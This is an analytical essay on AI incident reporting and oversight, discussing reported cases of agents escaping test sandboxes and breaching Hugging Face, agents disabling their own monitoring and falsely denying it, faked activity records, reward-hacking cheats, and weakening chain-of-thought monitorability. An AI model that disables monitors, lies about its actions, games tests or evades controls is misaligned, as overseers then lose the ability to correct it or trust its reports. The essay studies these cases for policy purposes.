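LawAI argues that no developer can confidently judge whether an incident shows materially increased catastrophic risk, so a law should not depend on that judgment. It proposes that California require a report whenever one of these happens, whether or not anyone is harmed:

- someone gets unauthorized access to unreleased model weights, changes them or takes them
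- a model circumvents its developer's controls
- a model carries out an autonomous cyberattack
- a model damages or disrupts critical infrastructure

Deaths, serious injuries and substantial property damage would also count if a model materially contributed to them in certain ways, including through a cyberattack or loss of control.

The Hugging Face case seems to support the proposal. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission. If the 15-day deadline had run from then, a report would have been due by mid-June, more than three weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The report might have changed nothing, since the state could have filed away a short description without acting on it. But someone at OpenAI would have had to write it, and might then have asked what else the agents had been doing.

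Such triggers would still miss incidents that the developer never discovers. The deadline runs from the day of discovery, so a company that looks less hard has less to report. LawAI would add a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, but a security engineer would have to judge whether a company's procedures were reasonable.

A trend can also be more alarming than any single event in it. OpenAI found afterwards that, during a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for hidden files, network settings and the limits of their tools. Many of those attempts may have broken no control, but the rising rate was a warning. LawAI would try to catch this kind of danger with quarterly risk reports and a duty to report near misses and anything else the developer believes bears materially on public safety. That last duty again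 depends on the developer's judgment, and the staff who let the test continue on 27 June might not have thought the message board worth reporting.

Judging whether an agent "circumvents" a control also takes more than observing what it did. Someone has to know what the control was for, and in practice this will be an engineer at the company. For example, it is unclear whether the agent that left a note on 12 May about a missing file circumvented anything. OpenAI had not given it a way to communicate with other agents, but it did have permission to use the service where it left the note.

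The same word largely determines how many trivial reports the state would get. California alleges that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. If five large developers each had as many cases, the state would receive about 400 reports, which a small office could read. But OpenAI describes most cheating by its models as simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website. If the website was off limits, even that could count as circumventing a control. Suppose a developer runs a million attempts at tasks each day and an agent gets around some restriction in one of every 100,000. It would have 10 reports a day, or 3,650 a year, and five such developers would send more than 18,000. (The figures in this second case are invented.)

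The state could reduce the number of reports by accepting one for all events with the same cause. The 1,200 agents on the message board would then count as one incident. Deciding which events share a cause is technical work, but the developer has to do it anyway to fix the problem.

Even with these gaps, LawAI's triggers would improve on the current rule. An engineer with access to the logs can usually establish whether a control failed, but nobody can reliably measure a change in the probability of catastrophe. California seems to be moving in this direction. The governor's executive order asked for a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover losses of control like this one, and the November 2026 recommendations that followed include expanded incident reporting. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according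 to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI also wants a stronger law.

### How serious was it?

The agents read 956 secrets inside OpenAI, but that number is little help to someone who doesn't know what the secrets opened. Reading them could have been trivial or disastrous. They included credentials for the monitoring tool that was supposed to catch this kind of activity, and the agents eventually gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. A security engineer can explain what an attacker could have done from there, such as hiding its activity or reaching other systems. LawAI thinks the incident was serious because of how the agents behaved. They got around the barriers separating them from the internet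 and from one another, and successfully faked records of what they had done.

The incident was much smaller when measured by the harm it caused. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products, and Hugging Face recovered. Whether to rate incidents by the harm they caused or the harm they could have caused is a value choice, and SB 53 mostly uses the harm caused. Aviation regulators investigate near misses because they expect to learn from them, and California could decide to do the same. An engineer would then estimate how close each near miss came to causing harm.

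In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". He could hold both views because the first is about damage and the second is about a company's software being in a government health system at all.

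The delay also makes severity harder to rate. If a government learns of a breach three months late, records that could have confirmed or contradicted the developer's account may be gone. By then the developer has had time to investigate, decide what the incident meant and choose its words, and officials are poorly placed to check the first description they read. Even if that description is completely accurate, it can lead them to see the incident as the developer does.

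An overseer should ask when the developer first had evidence of the breach, which may be later than the day it happened. If OpenAI found out in June, it kept quiet for months, but if it found out in September, its monitoring had missed a breach of a government system, which might be worse. A lawyer with the power to demand the company's internal alerts and messages should be able to find the date in them.

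### Finding the cause

Explaining why the agents behaved as they did takes the most technical depth. OpenAI names four patterns: cheating to get a better score, persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. OpenAI's training had probably made the cheating worse. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software instead broke into its testing environment, copied the original and received a high reward.

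OpenAI's evidence for the second pattern is that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (about 22%), yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on the message board. Impossible tasks and misbehaviour clearly went together. But agents would naturally ask for help with the hardest problems, so the figure doesn't establish that removing those tasks would have prevented the misbehaviour. Finding out would require running the test again without them.

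OpenAI ran one experiment of this kind. It gave a model the standing instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT, and found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure "can drop over 100x". This is useful evidence, but OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. "Can" may also mean that this was the best of several results. And a hundredfold drop means little without the starting rate. If half of all runs had led to a break-in, 1 in 200 still would after the drop.

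The UK's AI Security Institute tried more systematically to explain its own test incident of July 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident, changing one condition at a time. If the attack rate falls after a change, the condition they changed probably contributed to the attacks. The model's belief that its targets were not real cannot be the whole explanation, because the model also often attacked when it could recognise that real people would be hurt.

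A lay reader can follow that logic but could not have done the work or found its weak points. The replay must match the original closely enough that the model behaves as it did before, and a small change in wording may alter more than the investigator intended. Models also behave differently from one run to the next. Suppose a model attacks in 6 of 20 replays under the original conditions and in 3 of 20 after a change. The attack rate has halved, but with so few runs the true difference could range from a rise of about 11 percentage points to a fall of about 41. Only someone who knows this would insist on hundreds of runs. Experts may disagree even when the experiments are good, as the institute and Anthropic still do about why newer Claude models did better in the replays.

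Technical depth is also of limited use if the developer decides what the experts may examine. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, investigate the Hugging Face incident independently, but they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen the first signs in May. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to look into how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how well it had responded. A regulator therefore can't use their findings about the agents, however good, to judge whether OpenAI was careless. Anyone can learn about these limits by reading the terms of the investigation before its conclusions.

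*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI's technical report contains almost none of the agents' reasoning and none of the employees'. OpenAI's shorter public account quotes the agents at length but has nothing similar from the staff who saw the alert on 27 June and let the test continue. An outsider would find the staff's reasoning much easier to understand.

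### "Benign"

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Boone reports that California cites this disclosure in its lawsuit. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were trying too hard to finish their work, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

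OpenAI deserves credit for admitting that it did not know the cause and for disclosing the false denial. But "benign" is a conclusion about that cause. Readers who remembered only that word would be more reassured than the evidence justifies. The word could also affect how seriously people rate the incident, although a monitor that an agent has switched off is equally useless whatever the agent was trying to do.

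Over-persistence might explain why an agent would disable a monitor in its way, but it less easily explains why the agent would lie about it afterwards. A specialist could test the idea by replaying the cases with an easier task, or with an explicit option to stop, and checking whether the agent still disabled the monitor. An overseer without technical training could ask whether OpenAI had tried this, and what result would have led it to drop the word "benign".

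### Choosing a response

Some incident responses are purely technical. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI restricted access to the main model's weights, built stronger barriers between its tests and the internet, and delayed major training runs while it checked its safeguards. Only engineers can judge whether the new barriers will hold.

A company can also decide part of its response in advance. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Engineers still have to investigate the alert, but they no longer have to prove a danger before they stop a test. A board of directors could decide without technical training whether responders should stop a test when they are in doubt, because the choice is between losing some work and risking an escape. If a rule like this had covered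 the alert of 27 June, the test might have stopped almost two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began.

California's November recommendations would give the state a similar decision. They would require developers to have verified shutdown procedures for their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. An official with that power could not wait months for experiments to find the cause. They would need someone on call who could explain within hours what the model had access to, whether a shutdown would stop it, and who else relied on it. The official would still decide whether to accept the consequences of a false alarm.

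California has so far responded through the courts. The Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI and, on 16 November, sued it under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so the case does not depend on whether the incident met SB 53's reporting threshold. According to Smalley, California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. State regulators had also accused the robotaxi company Cruise of withholding information after a crash in 2023. OpenAI replies that it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations.

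The state is seeking $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 or so losses of control as one violation, the total would be about $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The changes the state wants a judge to order could matter much more. To write an order that OpenAI could follow and the state could enforce, the judge would need engineers to specify what safe testing requires.

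## What can claims about a model's inner workings show an outsider?

A developer can also try to explain a model's behaviour by looking inside the model, which researchers call interpretability. For example, Anthropic estimated how often Claude Mythos 5.2 treated an audit as a test by using tools to look for signs of this in the model's internal activity. Every frontier lab now has a team trying to figure out what its own AI is doing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

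A model turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and recalculates the list many times before it produces any text. Researchers call these numbers activations. Anyone with access to the model can record them, but their meaning is hard to work out. Developers' claims about them usually rest on a probe, a feature or an intervention.

### Probes, features and interventions

A probe is a simple formula that reads a property from a model's activations. To build one for deception, researchers run the model on examples where they know it is honest and others where they know it is not. They record the activations and fit a formula that separates the two sets, then try the formula on new examples. If it still works, the activations contain information correlated with deception, but that doesn't prove that the model uses this information. The probe may also be detecting something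 other than deception, such as sales talk if most of the deceptive examples were sales pitches.

Even an accurate probe can mislead when deception is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive conversations and flags 1% of honest ones, and that 1 conversation in 1,000 is deceptive. In 100,000 conversations, it will flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones, so more than nine in ten of its alarms will be false. The developer could still truthfully report that the probe catches 95% of deception.

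A feature is a pattern of activations that researchers believe represents a concept, such as legal language. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a very large dictionary:

activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a pattern in the dictionary, and each z is the strength of that pattern. The method is called sparse because almost every z is zero for any one token. To name a pattern, a person or another AI reads the passages where it is strongest and looks for what they have in common. A circuit is a group of connected features that researchers believe carries out some step of the model's work.

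A well-chosen name for a pattern inside a model shows that the pattern tends to appear with a certain kind of text, but not that it appears only there or that the model has no other way to represent the same concept. Even if a developer reports that a model's "deception feature" stayed inactive, the model may have deceived someone in a way that the feature doesn't cover.

In an intervention, researchers test whether a pattern inside a model affects its output by strengthening or suppressing the pattern, running the model again and comparing the results. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes an example from the research lab Transluce. A small model, Llama 3.1-8B, had wrongly answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The researchers found that some of its strongest activations usually went with dates, the 9/11 attacks or Bible verses.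 In dates and Bible verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model answered correctly.

This is better evidence than a label alone, because changing the activations changed the answer. But it concerns one mistake in one small model. The website, which promotes a book about the dangers of advanced AI, praises the work but notes that the same fault would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program. Interventions can also mislead if they are large enough to disrupt the model generally. For example, a model might stop lying after an edit because it can no longer form a coherent plan.

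### A convincing picture without the mechanism

Technical depth matters for checking these claims because a method can produce a convincing picture of a mechanism that isn't there. Researchers learned this from saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a model's decision. If a model labels a photo "bird" and the map highlights the bird, the model seems to have based its label on the bird.

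In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depended on the model at all. They replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, kept producing almost the same maps. With two others, a viewer could still make out the bird in the image after they had randomised several layers, but the signs of the map's values, which show whether each part of the image counted for or against the label, were no longer related to the originals. Two more methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed because their maps changed substantially.

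The researchers also trained models on images with shuffled labels, so the models could memorise the answers but could not learn what a handwritten zero looks like. Some maps for these models still highlighted most of the zero. An edge detector, a basic filter that uses no trained model, produced very similar pictures. The maps had looked right largely because the object's outline was already in the image.

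It took an experiment to discover this, because studying a single map more carefully could not have revealed it. Specialists later questioned the experiment. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the randomisation test depended on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on new tasks with several objects in each image, where the researchers knew which object determined the label.

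Newer methods have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights. In many settings, the resulting features scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as features from trained models. In a typical test, one AI writes a label for a feature and another uses the label to predict which passages will activate it. A random model has learned no concepts, so a good score can't prove that the model learned a feature. The score may partly reflect patterns in the text itself.

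Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They began with artificial data built from 3,200 known patterns, so they could check the answers. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true patterns, and the fourth found 43%.

The researchers then used real language models to compare normal autoencoders with versions whose patterns, or the conditions that activated them, had to stay random or nearly random.

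| Test | Normal autoencoder | Random or near-random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the model's activity it can reconstruct | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a feature's label predicts which passages activate it | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a single feature identifies a topic, sentiment or similar property | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How cleanly an edit changes one fact and leaves others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

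The last row is especially awkward for developers because it comes from interventions. A successful edit might make a model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. If near-random patterns allow equally clean edits, a clean edit doesn't prove that researchers have found the units the model uses.

Training an autoencoder achieves more than the table alone might suggest. The closest match in editing came from a version whose patterns could move, as long as each kept a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Such a pattern has some room to learn, because it can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction unrelated to its starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). When the researchers fixed the patterns completely, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, though single features still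 identified properties nearly as well. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a critique of the tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. Understanding why takes some geometry, so interpreting the criticism also requires technical depth.

### Do explanations from the inside persuade too easily?

Lay readers may also give this kind of explanation too much credit. *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008) provides the best-known evidence. In that study, Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people how satisfying they found explanations of psychological findings. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while bad ones merely restated it. Some versions also mentioned the brain without adding to the logic.

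One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. The version with neuroscience added began with the claim that brain scans show the effect is due to frontal lobe circuits "known to be involved in self-knowledge".

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff et al., 2024) summarises the results of the original study. All three groups (81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 experts) rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations. It did not raise the experts' ratings of bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones. The student group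 was small, but its result suggests that a short course may not protect overseers from this effect.

Later studies mostly support the effect. A meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, covering 60 experiments and 13,800 participants, found a mild but statistically clear effect on laypeople. In an online experiment with 430 people, Väth and colleagues found that adding neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. The results differed in their classroom data, where 887 biology and biochemistry students rated explanations of the curse of knowledge from −2 to 2 between 2008 and 2022. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed that of the bad one, from −0.04 to 0.07. Several studies have failed to replicate a related claim, that pictures of brains make an argument more persuasive, according to *Free Will and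 the Brain Disease Model of Addiction*.

These experiments used explanations of human psychology, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. Participants rated short passages with nothing at stake, whereas an official reviewing a safety claim can take longer and ask for help. But Väth and colleagues describe a study in which people preferred, across several sciences, explanations that referred to smaller parts or more basic processes. Interpretability offers this kind of explanation, so some of the effect probably carries over to AI.

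The distinction between good and bad explanations also applies to claims about a model's inner workings. For example, "the model refused because its refusal feature was active" may only repeat that the model refused, without giving a cause, if researchers named the feature after noticing that it was active whenever the model refused.

### The black box that had supposedly been opened

In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the problem of understanding AI models had been solved. The committee had called for evidence between July and September that year for its inquiry into large language models, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. In its *Written evidence on Large Language Models*, the firm argued for open-source AI and against overbearing regulation.

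If Anyone Builds It quotes the controversial passage, in which the firm acknowledged that supporters of safety guidelines often describe AI models as black boxes whose logic nobody can see. But the firm claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. It did not specify the advancements. The firm made the same claim in a 2023 statement to the US president, which prominent technologists signed. One of its partners, Martin Casado, repeated the claim at a US Senate forum.

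Researchers who worked on the problem rejected the claim. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say people don't understand how neural networks work. When pressed, Casado later conceded that the statement was untrue. John Carmack, a programmer who had signed the statement to the president, called the claim "clearly incorrect" and said he hadn't proofread it. *If Anyone Builds It* reports no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

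A committee member without technical training could have become suspicious of the claim, because it was convenient for an investor in AI companies and came without an example. Asking "which advancements?" and then calling one interpretability researcher would probably have been enough. The committee would have needed more help if the firm had cited that year's sparse autoencoder research, which did find readable features in small models. A specialist would have had to explain how far that was from following a large model's reasoning. The specialist could also have pointed out that publishing a model's weights lets anyone inspect the numbers but doesn't explain them, so open-source models are not transparent in the relevant sense.

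Researchers have made progress since then but have not solved the problem. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), whose title alone contradicts the 2023 claim. The same year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* accepts this as a description of the connections inside a model, but warns against treating everything a model does as a mystery. A company can also exaggerate its ignorance, for instance to avoid explaining a failure that its own training choices made likely.

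### Reading the chain of thought

A model's chain of thought is in ordinary language, so anyone can read it, and it can be valuable evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that checking it for misbehaviour can work far better than checking only actions and outputs. But the model produces this text, and it may leave out what actually influenced the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the real influences. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda called the ability to monitor chains of thought convenient but "very fragile".

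One way to test faithfulness is to change the task, for example by adding a hint, and see whether the model's answers shift. A second model, the monitor, then reads only the chain of thought and judges whether the change influenced the answer. OpenAI's score depends on both catching the cases where it did and clearing those where it didn't, so a monitor can't do well by flagging everything.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from the chain of thought, compared with earlier models. Much of the decrease came from Astra writing less, with chains of thought that were often shorter than those of GPT-5.6 Sol and more often empty or nearly empty. When Astra wrote more, most of the difference disappeared.

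In two of the tests it did not close. One measured whether a patient's opinion influenced answers to health questions. The opinion did shift Astra's answers, but Astra's chain of thought gave a reason that looked independent of the opinion. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did. This case shows that a model's chain of thought does not always disclose more than its final answer.

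Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought much better than earlier models. OpenAI gave models problems with an instruction about how to write their reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. When the chain of thought was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In another example, Astra was asked a trivia question and told to think about anything else. It described sunlight on a wooden desk in its chain of thought and still gave the right answer. It can also do many more tasks than its predecessors without writing any reasoning.

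These results don't show that Astra routinely hides its reasoning, because OpenAI had asked for the unusual text. Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to, but OpenAI found no sign that it could conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated writing. So a task that Astra can't do without written reasoning should still leave evidence. Even so, a clean chain of thought (CoT) is now weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was for Sol. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who has written that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

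OpenAI released Astra anyway, which was partly a value choice, and cited tests in which Astra misbehaved less than Sol. In one, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with each model, and an automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But in OpenAI's other tests, monitors were generally worse at judging Astra, even when they could see its actions as well as its reasoning. Astra's lower count could therefore be partly due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

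Missed cases could explain the whole difference only if the monitor caught less than half as large a share of Astra's serious misbehaviour as of Sol's. That would be a big drop, and monitors given only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol, so much of the improvement is probably real. An overseer can still ask OpenAI what share of known misbehaviour this monitor catches for each model. Engineers would have to measure that share, but the overseer doesn't need technical depth to see why it matters.

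### What a lay reviewer can ask

The most useful question about a probe, a feature or an edit is whether the researchers ran a control, such as applying the same method to a model with random weights or editing a random pattern of the same size. A label score of 0.90 is much less impressive if a near-random baseline scored 0.87. If the developer ran no such comparison, the reviewer can ask for one before paying a specialist to examine the result.

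An outsider can also ask whether the finding predicted anything new. Researchers who already know how a model behaved can usually find some internal pattern that seems to explain it. If they have really found why a model cheats, they should be able to predict some new tasks on which it will cheat, or name an edit that will stop it. Transluce's work passes a modest version of this test, because the labels suggested which activations to suppress, and suppressing them corrected the answer.

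A finding can be real but explain little of a model's behaviour. Suppose that suppressing a feature reduces cheating from 40% of runs to 30%. The feature probably matters, but three-quarters of the cheating remains, and the developer hasn't explained it. The reviewer should ask how much of the behaviour remains after the feature is suppressed, and whether the researchers tested this on more than one model and more than a handful of prompts.

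A reviewer can remove a finding about a model's inner workings from the developer's safety case and check whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the reviewer may not need to settle whether the finding is right. But if the developer believes a model is honest mainly because a deception probe stayed inactive, the overseer needs a specialist who can examine the model's internals and try to make the probe fail.

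## Can technical questions be separated from value choices?

Technical questions can't always be separated from value choices, because specialists often have to make value choices to produce a technical finding. Suppose a specialist finds that a developer's deception probe misses 5% of deceptive conversations. Someone still has to decide whether 5% is too many. An overseer without technical depth could make that decision and leave the measurement to specialists, but would then also be leaving them any value choices involved in producing the number.

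### Assessing a risk and managing it

American regulators of toxic chemicals faced this problem in the 1970s. Congress had passed a series of laws to protect public health, and critics attacked the agencies' decisions on saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. Some wanted to take the scientific work away from the agencies that wrote the rules. Congress ordered a study, which the National Research Council published as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book.

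The committee defined risk assessment as using facts to work out how a hazard affects people's health. It has up to four steps, which determine whether a chemical causes a particular harm, how the probability of harm changes with the dose, how much of the chemical people are exposed to, and how large and uncertain the overall risk is. Risk management is choosing what to do, which also involves economic, social and political concerns. In AI oversight, a trial of whether a model helps novices make a weapon would be risk assessment, and deciding whether to release the model, or where to set a compute threshold, would be risk management.

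The Red Book does not fully separate science from policy. The committee acknowledged that every step of an assessment has points where the evidence is insufficient and the assessors must choose between plausible assumptions. Because those choices can involve policy as well as science, the committee called them "risk assessment policy" to distinguish them from the broader decisions about what to regulate and at what cost.

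The committee recommended that agencies keep assessment and management distinct in their reasoning and documents, but advised against assigning them to different organisations. Assessors and managers need to talk to each other, and a separate body would be slower to respond to regulators' needs. Reorganising would also not fix the main problem, a lack of data. Instead, the committee wanted written assessments that explained the choice of each assumption, independent scientific review, and uniform guidelines that fixed many of the choices in advance. Guidelines also make it harder for an agency to look at the data and then pick assumptions that give the answer it wants.

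### Questions that science cannot answer

Some gaps in the evidence are too large for any realistic experiment to fill. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg calls the questions these gaps leave open trans-scientific, meaning that they are questions of fact that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer.

His main example is the effect of low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays doubled the natural mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that standard-setting bodies then considered acceptable, would raise the rate by half a percent. Detecting such a small rise directly would take about 8 billion mice at 95% confidence, or 195 million at 60%. Regulators therefore had to make an assumption about how the effect shrinks with the dose.

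Very rare disasters cause a similar difficulty. Engineers combined the failure rates of individual parts to estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at perhaps one in ten million per reactor per year. But they could not prove they had thought of every way a reactor might fail. Checking the estimate directly would mean running something like 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and even then they should expect only one accident. Anyone estimating the probability that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe has the same problem, with a much shorter operating record and less reliable data on the parts.

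Weinberg wanted scientists to settle everything they could. Facts still in dispute could go to formal hearings, where each side would present its case and face cross-examination. Disputes about values, such as whether a supersonic airliner was worth its cost, belonged to politics.

The boundary can move, however, because science may later answer some questions that it cannot answer yet. *Science and Trans-Science*, a letter to the journal that published Weinberg's article of the same title, distinguishes these questions from those that science can never answer. An overseer should fund research on the questions that science may later answer, but shouldn't wait for research to settle the others.

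### How sure is sure enough?

Weinberg left ordinary scientific questions to scientists. Some philosophers doubted that even these were free of values. Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that philosophers had tried to keep science above the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s by insisting that theories be justified by reason and evidence alone. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this was impossible. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

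Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. In a 2000 paper, Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research. Her example was a set of dioxin studies in which pathologists disagreed about which of the same rat liver slides showed tumours. A pathologist classifying a borderline slide could err in either direction, and so has reason to consider which error would do more harm. AI evaluators are in the same position when they grade a half-right answer to a question about weapons.

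A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, C the cost of wrongly holding it back, and L the loss from wrongly releasing it. Releasing the model has an expected cost of *p* × L, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C. Holding it back is the better choice when the first is larger than the second, which works out as

*p* > C / (C + L)

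Two officials could agree that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous but disagree about how bad it would be to release a dangerous model.

| Loss from a wrong release | Hold back if *p* is above | Expected cost of releasing at 5% | Expected cost of holding back at 5% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 99C | 1% | 4.95C | 0.95C | Hold back |
| L = 9C | 10% | 0.45C | 0.95C | Release |

Neither official has made a technical mistake. More testing will bring them together only if it pushes the estimate below 1% or above 10%.

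The formula also shows when a technical dispute doesn't need to be settled. If one expert puts the danger at 3% and another at 8%, the first official should hold the model back and the second should release it, whichever expert is right. The disagreement affects the decision only if the threshold falls between the two estimates, as it would at 5% if L were 19 times C. An overseer who first works out how large L is relative to C may therefore need less technical help than they expected.

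A developer may draw the line at a higher risk than the public would, because it bears most of the burden of holding a model back, while other people bear much of the harm from a bad release. If L is really 99C but the developer would bear only a tenth of it, its own line is C / (C + 9.9C), or about 9%. At a 5% risk, it would release a model the public would want held back, even if its estimate of the risk was honest.

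The calculation is cruder than any real decision, because developers can delay a release or restrict it to vetted users, and nobody knows L or *p* precisely. But the decision still depends on the potential losses, even if nobody states them.

The best-known reply to Rudner is Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), which argues that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do with it. The same hypothesis may bear on many decisions, each with different consequences of error, so scientists have no single standard of proof to apply. In the example above, a scientist who reports "5%" serves both officials equally well without siding with either.

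Rudner had anticipated this. He thought that a scientist who reports 5% has accepted the hypothesis that 5% is the right figure, so the problem returns. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), concedes that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Part of her case concerns how they have to report. If an adviser may describe a danger only as low, medium or high, and thinks it is on the border between two of these, either choice makes one kind of error more likely.

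AI developers rarely give an overseer the probability that Jeffrey had in mind. They usually report whether a model has reached a threshold, which means deciding to accept or reject a hypothesis. Publishing probabilities would help, but they would still depend on smaller choices within the tests.

### What does a refusal count as?

OpenAI had to make one of these smaller choices when it tested GPT-6 Astra's knowledge of biology. Astra refused some of the test questions, so its raw scores could understate what it knew. In the system card, OpenAI counts these refusals as successes "to calculate a conservative upper bound on performance" and also publishes the unadjusted scores.

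OpenAI chose to risk overestimating what Astra knows rather than underestimating it. That is sensible if missing a dangerous ability is much worse than adding unnecessary safeguards, as when L is 99 times C.

OpenAI used four tests to judge whether Astra had reached its High threshold, which concerns help for novices. The middle column of scores below shows the share of answered questions that Astra got right, assuming that refusals account for the whole gap between OpenAI's two published scores.

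| Test | OpenAI's line | Refusals count as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |

The scoring rule changes the result on only one test, a set of 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people normally pick up in a laboratory. The two scores imply that Astra got 38 right and 6 wrong, and refused or only partly answered the other 16. If OpenAI had counted those 16 as failures, Astra would have crossed the line on two of the four tests instead of three. Treating them as blind guesses among four options would add about four correct answers and bring the score to 70%,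 still below the line.

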